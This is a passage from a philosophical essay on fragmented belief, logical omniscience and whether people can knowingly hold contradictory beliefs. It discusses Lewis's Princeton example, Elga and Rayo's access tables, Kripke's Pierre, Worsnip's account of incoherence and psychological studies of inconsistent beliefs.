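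According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Stalnaker criticised this model in a 1991 paper and said that we fall short of omniscience because computational limits make some of what is implicit in our beliefs inaccessible to us. Information can be stored but hard to access. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, illustrate this with the reverse phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s. These listed the same entries as ordinary phone books but in order of number, so a hacker could quickly find out whose number he had. With an ordinary phone book he would have had to read hundreds of pages. Information can also be easy to access without having been stored in advance. Here Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with buying books. A customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand.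 Similarly, a person can act on information at once even if she had no sentence for it already stored.

Representing beliefs as lists of sentences also causes trouble for decision theory. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) consider a pianist who could press a key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If she attaches credences to sentences and they needn't be coherent, she may expect more good from the option under one description than under the other. The theory then needs a rule for which description counts. Elga and Rayo don't claim that such a rule is impossible, but the possible-worlds model avoids the problem.

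### Nassau Street and the railway

Stalnaker's second reply keeps the model but gives each person several belief states. This is *fragmentation*, the division of a mind into bodies of belief that guide action in different circumstances and need not agree. The best-known example is a confession. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), says that he used to believe three things about Princeton, the town where he worked:

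1. Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
2. The railway nearby runs roughly north–south.
3. The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

He used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. If the street is within 20 degrees of east–west and the railway within 20 degrees of the street, the railway is at most 40 degrees from east–west. It is then at least 50 degrees from north–south, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

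Lewis explains that his beliefs formed two overlapping fragments, one containing the first and third beliefs and the other the second and third. Each fragment is consistent, so each corresponds to a non-empty set of worlds. The street and the railway both run roughly east–west in the worlds of the first fragment and roughly north–south in those of the second. He never used both fragments at the same time. When he put them together, he came to think that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

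On Lewis's account, a person believes something if it is true in at least one of her fragments. Lewis therefore believed each of the three claims without believing their conjunction, which is true in neither fragment. Davidson reached a similar conclusion about the man who believes both that he is bald and that he is not. Closure holds only for inferences whose premises all come from one fragment. An inference from a single premise always meets this condition, but an inference from two beliefs may not, because they may come from different fragments. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, applies the idea to an author who believes each claim in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake.

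Lewis says little about how his beliefs affected his behaviour, but Egan describes this in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. If someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points across the street. If someone on the train asks him, he points along the tracks. To get from the street to the tracks or back, he walks at right angles to them. No one guided by a single map of Princeton would do all of this. Egan thinks a theorist who insists on a single map must deny that some of this behaviour is guided by belief, although it all seems equally deliberate.

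Egan also describes cases without any inconsistency. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether the name is Gretl, she answers "Yes, of course." When a storm cut the power to the house during a film, a friend of Egan's went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same power. The friend believed that computers run on electricity but failed to use that belief when deciding what to do. These examples make it plausible that people have beliefs they can use for some purposes and not for others. They don't yet show that the beliefs people use together are closed and consistent.

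### A credence function for every situation

Elga and Rayo turn fragmentation into a theory of rational choice. They begin with a problem for anyone who wants to require people to respect some logical entailments but not all. Suppose John Watson has more credence in "It is sunny and windy" than in "It is sunny". If he understands the word "and", that is irrational. It seems that he should respect every *obvious* entailment, meaning that he should never have more credence in the premise than in the conclusion. But if A obviously entails B, and B obviously entails C, then his credence in A can't exceed his credence in B, which can't exceed his credence in C. So he must also respect the entailment from A to C, even if it isn't obvious. Since long proofs consist of short steps, anyone with a single set of credences would have to be logically omniscient to meet the requirement.

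Elga and Rayo therefore give each person many credence functions, one for each kind of situation in which she might have to choose, and set them out in an *access table*. One of their examples is a woman trying to find an English word that ends in "mt". She knows the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but she can't think of it. In the row for working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind, she has high credence that there is an English word spelled "d-r-e-a-m-t". In the row for working on it without "dreamt" in mind, she has low credence in the same proposition. Each row is a coherent probability function over possible worlds, and on their theory she acts rationally if she does what has the highest expected value according to the row for her present situation.

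Logic enters the table one piece at a time. When Watson attends to certain sentences, his credences in that situation must respect what "and", "or" and "not" mean as applied to those sentences, but needn't do so for others. Suppose Professor Moriarty's associate offers him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

Here S stands for "It is sunny" and W for "It is windy". The first half of the sentence is equivalent to S, and the second half to "It is windy, but not both windy and sunny". The whole sentence is therefore a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance. As long as he attends only to the whole sentence, he may think it has a fair chance of being true, and at any credence above 0.05 the bet looks worth taking. Once he attends to S and ¬W, he has to get their conjunction right, and he can then see that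 the first half amounts to S. After a few more steps he gives the sentence a credence of 0 and turns down the bet.

Watson's early credence comes from worlds in which "and" or "not" means something different, since there are no worlds in which it is both sunny and not sunny. Elga and Rayo thus rely on Stalnaker's idea that ignorance of logic is ignorance about words. Their notion of coherence is *local* because it concerns the sentences a person is attending to, and Watson can satisfy it in every row without being omniscient in any of them.

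Even local coherence may be too demanding. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who is considering whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. She correctly assigns these possibilities credences of 4/52 and 13/52, and assigns 1/52 to the ace of hearts. Local coherence requires her credence that the card will be an ace or a heart to be exactly 16/52, though in many settings we wouldn't call her irrational for missing this. The theory also requires Watson to add each logical insight he gains to every row of his table. *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), from Egan's website, objects that this is far too demanding and that it would be enough for Watson to update the row he is using. He could then get more credit the further the insight spread.

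Elga and Rayo also depart from Lewis on what it takes to have a belief. High credence in a single row is not enough, since the second row for the woman with the word puzzle gives a high credence to the claim that "dreamt" is not spelled that way, and she clearly doesn't believe it. Elga and Rayo propose that we attribute to a person whatever beliefs and other attitudes would lead her to behave more or less as her whole table predicts. So the rows of a table are guaranteed to be coherent, but in their theory a row is not a set of beliefs.

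### Too much logic in each fragment

Bjerring and Tang argue that fragmentation fails even if we grant Stalnaker that minds are fragmented and that logical ignorance is ignorance about words. Suppose that within a single fragment a student knows that the sentences "It rains" and "If it rains, the match is off" are true, and also knows that whenever "A" and "If A, then B" are true, so is "B". Then "The match is off" is true in every world of the fragment, so she knows that it is true. The same reasoning applies to each further step of a proof. Two premises and rules for two logical words can yield extremely complicated theorems, and the student would know all of them. She would still be logically omniscient within the fragment.

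One response is to deny that she ever has the premises and the rules in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang reply that such extreme fragmentation is psychologically implausible and would leave her unable to draw even the simplest conclusions. Another response is that she knows the rule in general but fails to recognise an instance of it. That happens when people don't grasp the form of a sentence, but she fully understands the sentences in this case.

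Elga and Rayo have a better reply, because no row of their table needs to contain the general rule. Each row contains only facts about the sentences Watson is attending to, and those don't entail the remote theorems. They could add that knowing a rule, like believing something, depends on the whole table, so the student knows the rule because she applies it correctly to each example that comes to her attention. Bjerring and Tang think it is ad hoc to deny her the general knowledge as well, since logic courses teach it. They also doubt that attention is so selective. If she has two sentences and their conjunction in mind, it would be strange if she couldn't attend to a slightly longer conjunction of the same parts.

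This argument doesn't refute the formal theory, because local coherence doesn't entail omniscience. But the theory avoids refutation by excluding an ordinary piece of knowledge from every row. According to the theory, when a student writes a rule on the board and thinks about what it means, no single state of the student represents the rule as holding for all sentences.

Chess raises a further problem for the theory. In an earlier blog post, *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, Schwarz considers a bad player who chooses the worse of two moves. The rules and the position together determine which move is better. Fragmentation implies that the player chose using a fragment that lacked one or the other, but he was thinking about both. In the 2026 post, Schwarz calls fragmentation "a crude simplification", though he finds it more promising than adding impossible worlds to the model. A typical player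 can combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and dividing his beliefs into fragments doesn't explain why the number matters. Schwarz suspects that the real difficulty is retrieving information in the form a task requires. The information may, for instance, be hard to find or convert.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops a rival explanation along these lines. It describes a simple machine that takes two formulas and tries to turn the first into the second by applying a rule. If it succeeds within a time limit, it reports that the first entails the second. The machine can detect that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, yet run out of time when given the first and the third. Its reports are therefore not closed, even though it works as designed. The limit on its processing explains this, and dividing the machine into fragments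 would add nothing to the explanation.

The same article questions whether fragmentation fits Lewis's example. The fragment that contains his first and third beliefs must also contain their consequence that the railway does *not* run north–south. He should then act on this in some situation, perhaps by denying that the railway runs north–south. But he may never have drawn that conclusion. If someone on Nassau Street had asked him which way the railway runs, he might well have said "north–south", just as he would have on the train.

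### Coherent by definition?

A defender can deal with that last possibility by adding a row to the table. In the new row, Lewis is standing on Nassau Street and answering a question about the railway, and he uses the fragment in which it runs north–south. An added row could save the claim that each fragment is coherent whatever Lewis had said. Elga and Rayo assume from the start that each row is coherent, so any incoherence in what a person does becomes a difference between rows. In the extreme case, every belief could have its own row. Any collection of beliefs would then consist of coherent fragments, provided that each belief could be true on its own. Even the people of O'Brien's Gullible, who believe whatever anyone tells them, would count as having coherent fragments.

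Norby makes a similar objection in *Against fragmentation*. He imagines a man called Magellan, whose three beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street conflict in the way Lewis's did. A fragmentationist says that Magellan will act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But Norby thinks that a fragment's being active is just its guiding what Magellan does, so the supposed law is only that Magellan will act on a belief when he is disposed to act on it. If psychologists discover which cues bring a belief to mind, they can describe those conditions without mentioning fragments. Norby also doubts that fragments match any divisions that psychologists recognise, since a cue can call up one memory but not another in the same memory system.

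The fragmentationist might fall back on the weaker claim that believers act on their beliefs in *some* circumstances. Norby replies that this doesn't distinguish believing something from merely going along with it. Suppose a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may talk for a while as if it were, to avoid interrupting. He acts in some circumstances as if the tooth is gold, without believing that it is. Norby allows that a further condition, perhaps about how beliefs arise, might exclude such cases. But he thinks believing should differ from going along in the part it plays in thought and action.

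The charge of triviality seems too strong. Any curve can be approximated by short straight lines, but it would be informative to learn that three lines are enough for a given curve. Likewise, Egan's version of Lewis needs only two maps of Princeton, and each explains where Lewis points, what he says and which way he walks. A list of cues for separate beliefs would not show that these actions go together. Elga and Rayo accept that the rows must be few enough to describe a person systematically and fine enough to fit her behaviour. They leave open whether each person has a single correct table or only more and less useful ones, and they don't expect the rows to match parts of the brain.

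Whether a few fragments are enough depends on the case. Schwarz thinks we have good reason to speak of fragments when a patient whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated points correctly to an object while sincerely saying that he has no idea where it is. But in arithmetic, if every calculation united two fragments, almost every mathematical belief would need its own fragment, and the only reason to suppose so would be to protect the theory. So the evidence can show that a mind's behaviour falls into a few patterns, each of which fits a coherent picture of the world, but not that fragments in general are coherent, because the theory's method of counting fragments guarantees that they are.

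This limits how far the possible-worlds model can explain why beliefs should be coherent. Within a fragment, coherence is guaranteed, so there is nothing to demand. Between fragments, where people go wrong, the model allows any amount of conflict and provides no reason to remove it. Elga and Rayo find a reason in the value of thinking. On their account, Watson should examine the parts of Moriarty's sentence because he expects to learn whether to take the bet. If he had expected more value from dwelling on a sweet childhood memory, he should have done that instead. On this version of the agency view, Lewis would have had no reason to sort out his beliefs about Princeton if nothing had depended on them. Yet he reports that his beliefs changed "straightway" when the fragments came together, and he does not mention weighing whether the change was worth making.

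## Can anyone knowingly hold contradictory beliefs?

Lewis revised his conflicting beliefs about Princeton as soon as he considered them together. Some philosophers think he had no choice, because nobody can knowingly hold contradictory beliefs. Others have denied that anyone can hold them at all.

### Three claims about what nobody can believe

"Nobody can believe a contradiction" could mean at least three things:

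- *No contradictory belief.* Nobody has a single belief that the shop is open and not open.
- *No contradictory pair.* Nobody believes that the shop is open and also has a separate belief that it is not open.
- *No knowing pair.* Nobody has both of these beliefs while aware of having both.

If no one can hold two beliefs that contradict each other, no one can do so knowingly. Apart from that, the claims about contradictory beliefs are more independent than they look. On Davidson's account, for instance, the man who deceives himself about going bald believes that he is going bald and also believes that he is not, but he does not believe that he both is and is not going bald.

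Aristotle gives an early version in the *Metaphysics*, where he says it is impossible "to believe the same thing to be and not to be". He knew that Heraclitus was supposed to have said such things, but answered that people don't necessarily believe what they say. He starts from the principle that contrary attributes can't belong to the same thing at the same time. He then claims that an opinion is contrary to any opinion that contradicts it, and concludes that one person can't hold both at once.

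The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* calls this a bad argument because it confuses believing that something is not so with not believing that it is so. Davidson relied on the same distinction in describing the balding man. The entry adds that Aristotle may have meant only that nobody can *rationally* believe such things. Aristotle also argues that people's not walking into wells shows that they think one thing and not its opposite. Their behavior is good evidence of what guides them at the well, but it doesn't show that they have no contrary belief that guides them elsewhere.

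### Pairs and single beliefs

David Armstrong argued in *Further Considerations about Belief* (1973) that a person can hold contradictory beliefs. In the least controversial cases, the logic is difficult and the person doesn't realise that the two beliefs conflict. But Armstrong thought that people could also hold beliefs that contradict each other quite obviously. The mind is large and untidy, and a person may fail to connect two beliefs, perhaps for emotional reasons.

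Eric Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, gives the example of a professor who is making a packed lunch for her children when she gets a message that their school has closed because of flooding. She broods over losing another day of writing while she keeps putting books in their bags. Her frustration makes sense only if she believes that the children are not going to school, and her packing makes sense only if she believes that they are. We can make sense of her having both beliefs because she isn't paying attention to what she is doing.

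Marcus still thinks that nobody could have the single belief that the children are going to school and not going. To believe a claim, a person must understand it well enough. Anyone who understands this one well enough knows that it can't be true, and nobody can believe what she takes to be false. The argument works only for contradictions that nobody could understand without recognising them as contradictions. In one example, Watson thought that Moriarty's long sentence about the weather had a fair chance of being true, although it was a contradiction, and with a little more confidence he would have believed it. Marcus has no general test for how much understanding a belief requires, but he allows that people can believe contradictions they don't recognise.

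Whether someone can hold a pair of contradictory beliefs depends, for Marcus, on whether the two are in mind together. A belief is in mind, in his sense, when the person couldn't come to believe its opposite without changing their mind. His belief that his name is Eric meets this condition even when he is thinking about something else. It follows by definition that nobody can have a contradictory pair in mind. The substantial claim is that people normally do believe things in this way. Marcus offers no argument for this and relies on his readers to recognise it in themselves.

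Suppose an expert advises you to keep your belief that the shop is open and to add the belief that it isn't. You refuse because the two are incompatible. If you first needed a further belief that they are incompatible, you would presumably also need a belief that those three claims are incompatible, then another about those four, and you would never get as far as refusing. Marcus's solution is that part of understanding any claim is knowing that if it is true, its negation is false, so you need no further belief. If he is right, people can't knowingly believe both a claim and its negation because of what it takes to understand a claim, not because they follow a further rule.

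### Beliefs in the impossible

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus accepted that a person can hold two beliefs that contradict each other, but she held that nobody can believe something impossible, even without realizing that it is impossible. *Thinking Impossible Things* compares her view to the principle that nobody can know what is false. On Marcus's view, someone who discovers that a claim she accepted is impossible should conclude that she only seemed to believe it.

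Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, finds three reasons in Marcus's work for denying that people can believe the impossible. One is that we think they can only because we picture believing as saying a sentence inwardly, and people can obviously say impossible things. Richard replies with a version of Aesop's fable about the dog that sees its reflection in a stream. In this version, a dog crossing on a plank puts down the piece of meat it is carrying to grab the piece it sees in the water, meaning to come back and carry off both. There is only one piece, so the dog believes, without using any sentences, that it can do something impossible: leave the meat in one place while picking it up in another.

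Barcan Marcus also reports that on learning that a claim was impossible, she would say that she had been wrong to think she believed it. Richard points out that if nobody can believe the impossible, then it is impossible that she believed the claim, and so she can't have *thought* that she believed it either.

Her remaining reason is that beliefs are supposed to guide action, and it is hard to say what it would be to act as if something impossible were true. She thought that someone who really believed an impossibility would behave incoherently. Richard answers that behaviour depends on how a person or animal is in touch with a thing, not only on which thing it is. The dog feels the meat in its mouth and sees it in the water, so its behaviour is not mysterious.

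In her last paper on the subject, Barcan Marcus retreated to proposing that we change our concept of belief so that we no longer describe anyone as believing the impossible. Brown (1991), in *Believing the impossible*, argues that her defence, if it succeeded, would justify rejecting many of our ordinary descriptions of what people believe. A mathematician might spend a year trying to prove a conjecture, stake her reputation on it, and be astonished when someone refutes it. If we can't say that she believed it, we have no good way to explain how she spent the year.

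### Pierre and London

In the most famous case of contradictory belief, the believer has not been careless. Saul Kripke (1979) imagined Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French. Because of what he has heard about a distant city called "Londres", Pierre says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, none of whom knows any French. He comes to say "London is not pretty", but he doesn't take back what he said in French, because he assumes he now lives in a different city from the one he heard about.

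Two ordinary rules for describing beliefs now imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty. The first is that a person who sincerely accepts a sentence he understands believes what it expresses. The second is that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Yet Pierre might be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. As Kripke puts it, he "lacks information, not logical acumen." No amount of reflection would show him that one of his beliefs is false, because he needs to learn that Londres is London.

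We could avoid the contradiction by denying that he has one of the beliefs, but it is hard to say which. He has as much reason to think London pretty as other French people who have heard the same stories do, and as much reason to think it ugly as his neighbours have. The problem also arises without translation. Frances (1999), in *Contradictory Belief and Epistemic Closure Principles*, describes Peter, who speaks only English and has heard of a philosopher and a pianist, both called Hellman, without realising that they are the same man. Peter thinks the pianist lives in Minneapolis and the philosopher lives elsewhere, so he has contradictory beliefs about where one man lives. Frances concludes that a person can be as rational as anyone ever gets and still consciously hold contradictory beliefs.

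Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts both descriptions of Pierre but denies that his beliefs are inconsistent. He describes a possible world in which the English beautified Bristol and renamed it after one Sir Ogdred Londer, and the French came to call it "Londres". London meanwhile decayed into slums, and Pierre ended up there. If somebody persuaded Pierre that this was the real world, he wouldn't be surprised, because it fits everything he believes. On the possible-worlds model, then, his beliefs are consistent, because they don't rule out every world. Lewis concludes that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" partly describes how Pierre's state of mind is connected to a particular city, and is not an exact description of how he takes the world to be.

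One could insist that the connection to the city is part of what Pierre believes. Then his beliefs really are contradictory but, as Lewis points out, we no longer have any reason to expect a good logician to notice. Either way, Pierre has not reasoned badly. His case also limits the claim that no one knowingly holds contradictory beliefs. Pierre can report each of his beliefs and think about both at once, but he can't recognise that one denies what the other affirms. The claim is plausible only for people who can recognise this.

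### Worsnip's account in full

Worsnip bases a general theory of incoherence on the difficulty of knowingly holding contradictory beliefs. He defines attitudes as incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them is disposed to give up at least one under full transparency. Full transparency rules out self-deception, fragmentation and every other failure to know one's own mind, but it doesn't require the person to realise that her attitudes break a rule.

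The professor is incoherent while she packs the lunches, because she *would* drop one of her beliefs if she noticed both. The definition excludes personal quirks and reactions that have nothing to do with the nature of the attitudes. Fink, in *What (in)coherence is not*, describes someone so afraid of becoming obese that he can't keep both intentions once he notices that he intends to eat sugar and intends to eat butter. His fear explains this, not the nature of intentions, so the two intentions are not incoherent.

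Worsnip wants to explain what very different kinds of incoherence have in common, and one of his main examples is a philosopher whose preferences about how to spend his Saturday are circular. He would rather work on his article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can write it in his pyjamas. He would rather volunteer than watch an old series of *Friday Night Lights*, because it seems callous to choose television over the homeless. But he would rather watch television than work on the article, because he has had a long week and nobody is morally obliged to write articles.

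It is easy to imagine the philosopher having these preferences as long as he compares the options two at a time. Worsnip thinks he will probably compare the article with the shelter, rule out the shelter and forget about it. He will then compare the article with the television, and spend the day watching television without ever having compared that with volunteering at the shelter. But if he had all three options clearly in view and sincerely announced all three preferences, Worsnip says that this would sound like a joke. The philosopher should feel some pressure to change one of them. If he feels none, they are only desires that each favour an option in some respect, not preferences all things considered.

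Worsnip treats beliefs about evidence in the same way. In one example, Fabian thinks that women find him extremely attractive. He also knows that men like him tend to overestimate how attractive they are, and that the women he approaches often ask him to leave them alone. When he reflects, he admits that his evidence is poor, but then he stops thinking about it and his belief survives. Fabian can keep both attitudes this way, but he could not calmly say "All my evidence suggests that I'm unattractive, but I'm very attractive" and mean it. Worsnip suggests that this is why people can't just decide to believe something for a reward, since they would have to believe it while knowing that they had no evidence for it.

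Worsnip's account keeps only part of Davidson's view of interpretation. An interpreter assumes that people tend to be coherent when they know their own minds, but not that they are sensible or well informed. When Tim wants a beer and heads for the fridge, we assume that his attitudes fit together and conclude that he thinks there is beer in it. We can conclude this even if he has good reason to be at a child-support hearing instead and has forgotten that he drank the last beer yesterday.

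### The dialetheist

A *dialetheist* holds that some contradictions are true. The usual candidates are paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. A dialetheist may say that this sentence is both true and not true. She knows she accepts both claims, has thought about them for years, and feels no pressure to give up either. She looks like a counterexample to Worsnip, since it seems possible to have her beliefs even if they are irrational.

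Worsnip replies that we don't have to accept the dialetheist's description of her own mind. Any theory of belief sets some condition that a believer must meet, and we can always imagine a clever person who says she believes something without meeting it and has a theory of why she doesn't have to. If we had to take such people at their word, they would refute every theory of belief. Worsnip grants that a dialetheist can believe the general claim that there are true contradictions, but he finds it hard to understand how she could knowingly believe both a particular claim and its negation.

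This doesn't show that her testimony is wrong, only that it isn't decisive. Worsnip adds that anyone who finds her beliefs easy to understand will probably also think they are coherent, and so will reject the rule against contradictory beliefs, at least as a rule without exceptions. In that case she is not a counterexample to his definition. That may be true of many philosophers, but a critic could consistently say that her beliefs are intelligible and still incoherent. Worsnip needs a reason to reject that combination other than his own definition. The paradoxes are also unusual, since nobody defends the view that a shop is open and not open in the same sense at the same time. Eric Marcus sets the paradoxes aside as possible exceptions to his claim that statements of the form "p and not-p" are unintelligible.

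### Weakness of will

Worsnip's hardest case is someone who believes she ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it. Many philosophers regard this as incoherent, but people seem able to do it knowingly. A man may think "I ought to apologise, but I'm not going to" and stay in that frame of mind indefinitely.

Worsnip could say that the man doesn't really think he ought to apologise, or that there is nothing incoherent about him. He has some sympathy with both replies but finds them too extreme. He proposes instead that incoherence comes in degrees, and that the more incoherent someone's attitudes are, the stronger the disposition to give one of them up. It is very hard to make sense of someone who says there is conclusive evidence that giving to charity saves lives but denies that it does. It is much easier to understand someone who says she ought to give away most of her earnings but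 isn't going to. She has the disposition to give up one of these attitudes, but something can block it.

This is a reasonable description of weakness of will, but it weakens the theory. If something can block the disposition in this case, perhaps something can block it for beliefs as well, and then a person could knowingly go on holding contradictory beliefs. Worsnip is inclined to be stricter about some requirements, but he says he would still count the more lenient theory as a version of his own.

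### States that disappear when noticed

Fink argues that the definition fails for some combinations of attitudes because nobody could be fully aware of them. Suppose a man intends to fix his car but has no belief that he intends to. Under full transparency, he would know about the intention and so believe that he has it, which means he would no longer have this combination of attitudes. We therefore can't ask whether he would keep the combination under full transparency.

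Worsnip could stipulate that a combination of attitudes is never incoherent if nobody could be aware of having it. Fink objects that people can't be aware of having contradictory beliefs either, so the stipulation would count the clearest case of incoherence as coherent. The objection works if Eric Marcus is right that contradictory beliefs can't be in mind together even for a moment. Worsnip usually makes the slightly weaker claim that people can't *sustain* such beliefs once they are aware of them. On that claim, someone could briefly be aware of having both beliefs before losing one.

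The other repair Fink considers is to loosen the notion of awareness, so that a person can be aware of an attitude without believing that he has it. The man could then be aware that he intends to fix his car and aware that he doesn't believe he intends to. He could hardly remain in that state, so the combination would count as incoherent. So would having any other attitude without believing that one has it. Adding the missing belief wouldn't help, because he would then need a belief about that belief, and so on without end. Fink remarks that the only realistic way to avoid incoherence would be to die, since anyone with even one attitude would be incoherent.

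This result is absurd, but it follows only from the looser notion of awareness, which Worsnip doesn't use and Fink himself finds almost inconceivable. Without that notion, the objection shows that the definition can't handle combinations that include ignorance of one's own mind. That is a real gap in a theory meant to cover all attitudes, but it doesn't affect contradictory beliefs about shops or cities.

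### What explains the disposition?

A critique in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023), agrees that incoherent attitudes have the feature Worsnip describes but denies that this is what makes them incoherent. Someone who notices that she has contradictory beliefs realises that something has to go and works out which, rather than losing one automatically, as the thought of snow may bring Christmas to mind. The natural explanation is that she has noticed the incoherence. But if incoherence explains the disposition to give up a belief, it can't consist in that disposition.

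Worsnip had anticipated a charge of circularity, and replied that we can describe these dispositions without using the word "coherence". That shows that his definition isn't circular, but it doesn't answer the complaint that his explanation is backwards. By 2021, however, he was making a more modest claim. As the critique reports, his book presents the disposition as something that all and only incoherent states share, which can serve as "a kind of test for incoherence". A test can reliably identify incoherent states without explaining why they are incoherent.

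The critique instead defines a person's attitudes as coherent if there is a logically possible world in which all of them are satisfied and she still has them. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention when the person carries it out. The professor is incoherent because there is no possible world in which both of her beliefs are true. The definition also explains why she would revise them, if we assume that anyone who believes something is committed to its being true.

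The two accounts disagree about some cases. Watson may know that he believes Moriarty's sentence and still feel no pressure to give it up until he has worked through the logic. If so, he is not incoherent by Worsnip's test, but he is incoherent from the start on the rival account, because no possible world makes the sentence true. Worsnip could accept this, since he treats it as an open question whether coherence requires full logical consistency. Pierre's case is awkward for the rival account. If his beliefs are about London itself, no possible world makes both true, so he is incoherent on that account even though his logic is faultless. To avoid this result, its defenders would need something like Lewis's view of what Pierre believes.

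The accounts also differ over closure, that is, over whether coherence requires people to believe what their beliefs together imply. Nadia's brother has two beliefs that together imply that the shop is shut, but no opinion on whether it is. Way finds it hard to imagine someone who has such beliefs in mind and isn't at all disposed to draw the conclusion. By Worsnip's test, the brother therefore seems to be incoherent even when he isn't thinking about the shop. But Worsnip denies that coherence requires people to draw every such conclusion, and Way can't see how Worsnip's account avoids that requirement. On the rival account, the brother is coherent, because there is a possible world in which his two beliefs are true and he still has no opinion. He becomes incoherent only if he also wants a true belief about whether the shop is open, because in any world where his two beliefs are true and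 this wish is satisfied, he believes that the shop is shut.

### Not really belief?

The treatment of the dialetheist raises the suspicion that nothing could ever count against Worsnip's approach. Whenever someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs knowingly, he can reply that one of them is really a pretence or a supposition. Worsnip agrees that his claims don't rule out any particular observation. He regards them as part of an account of what belief is, which psychologists need before they can look for beliefs. Any such account has to distinguish believing from supposing and pretending, so it will reclassify some states that people call beliefs.

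That is a good defence of having a definition, but a definition can still draw the line in the wrong place. Suppose a woman tells us, with both claims clearly in mind, that the shop is open and that it isn't. For each claim, we can check whether she plans around it, would bet on it, and would be surprised to find it false. If one of the two attitudes lacks these signs of belief, we have independent grounds for saying that it isn't a belief. If both had all of them, the only reason to call one a pretence would be to protect the theory. It is hard to imagine both attitudes having all the signs in this case, since she can't both set out to buy milk and stay at home because the shop is shut. It is easier to imagine with claims that call for no particular action, such as the dialetheist's claims about paradoxical sentences.

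In cases of weakness of will, Worsnip already accepts that a man can think he ought to apologise and still calmly refuse, if enough other signs show that he really thinks so. Treating beliefs the same way would mean giving up the claim that nobody can knowingly go on holding two contradictory beliefs, but keeping the claim that every believer has some tendency to drop one of them. People who showed every other sign of belief but felt no pull to revise when someone pointed out their contradictions would then be evidence against the disposition view.

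## How irrational can a person be and still have beliefs?

Philosophers invented most of this debate's examples of people with contradictory beliefs. The best-known real example, Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, rests on his own report. Nobody doubts that ordinary people are inconsistent too, but psychologists found it hard to show that anyone held inconsistent beliefs at the same time, and a careful demonstration came only in 2025.

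### Why contradictions are hard to catch

*Do Whales Have Hair?* (Sommer and Lombrozo 2025) sets three conditions for showing that a person has inconsistent beliefs. The same person must give the inconsistent answers, with no chance to learn anything in between. The answers must express beliefs, not guesses. And the person must admit that the answers conflict, since otherwise she may have understood the questions in an unexpected way.

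Earlier findings don't clearly show that people hold inconsistent beliefs. Vul and Pashler found that people who answer a question twice often give different answers, but they asked questions like "What percentage of the world's airports are in the U.S.?", and few people have any belief about that. Other researchers found people who explain disease both by microbes and by witchcraft. Those explanations aren't clearly inconsistent, because someone may think that witches work through microbes, or that microbes cause some illnesses and witches cause others.

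In *Dead and Alive*, a study of conspiracy theories, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) reported that the more their 137 participants believed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more they believed that she had been murdered. Among 102 other participants, the more people believed that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound, the more they believed that he was still alive.

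A correlation of this kind can appear even if nobody believes both theories. Imagine ten people who rate each theory about Diana from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Eight think she died in an accident and give both theories a 1. One suspects murder and gives the murder theory a 6 and the faked-death theory a 2. The last suspects a faked death and gives the reverse ratings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is about 0.29, because the eight people who reject one theory also reject the other.

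Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues tested this explanation in *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023), using four studies with 7,641 adults and 28 sets of contradictory theories. The positive correlations appeared again, but mostly because of people who believed the official accounts. Among people who rejected those accounts, they found a negative correlation when they pooled the results, especially for theories that disagreed about whether someone was dead or alive. Van Prooijen told the Association for Psychological Science that some people do believe both theories, but they are exceptions.

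*Still Very Much Dead and Alive* criticises how earlier studies assessed incoherence. It reanalyses data from 8,590 people using a stricter definition of incompatible theories and a measure based on probability. Probabilities matter because a person can be incoherent without believing any of the theories outright. If she has a credence of 0.4 in murder, 0.4 in a faked death and 0.4 in an accident, her credences add up to 1.2. But some people may endorse a conspiracy theory only to show what they think of the authorities, so even someone who endorses two incompatible theories may not believe both.

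### Do whales have hair?

Sommer and Lombrozo avoided politics where they could and asked about general knowledge. They wrote sets of three questions whose answers constrain one another, such as:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Whales do have a little hair, but someone who pictures a whale's smooth skin may answer no to the first question and then yes to the other two. Another set of questions covered the month in which the US presidential vote is certified, the date in 2021 when protesters stormed the Capitol, and the official event taking place there at the time. A person who answers "November", "6 January" and "certifying the vote" has contradicted herself.

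Each of the 500 participants in the first study answered one of four such sets. Some saw the questions in the order above, which Sommer and Lombrozo call *opaque* because nothing brings the relevant facts to mind before the first question. Others saw them in reverse, or *transparent*, order, so they said whether all mammals have hair and whether whales are mammals just before answering the question about whales' hair. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and the researchers did not count any set containing that answer as inconsistent.

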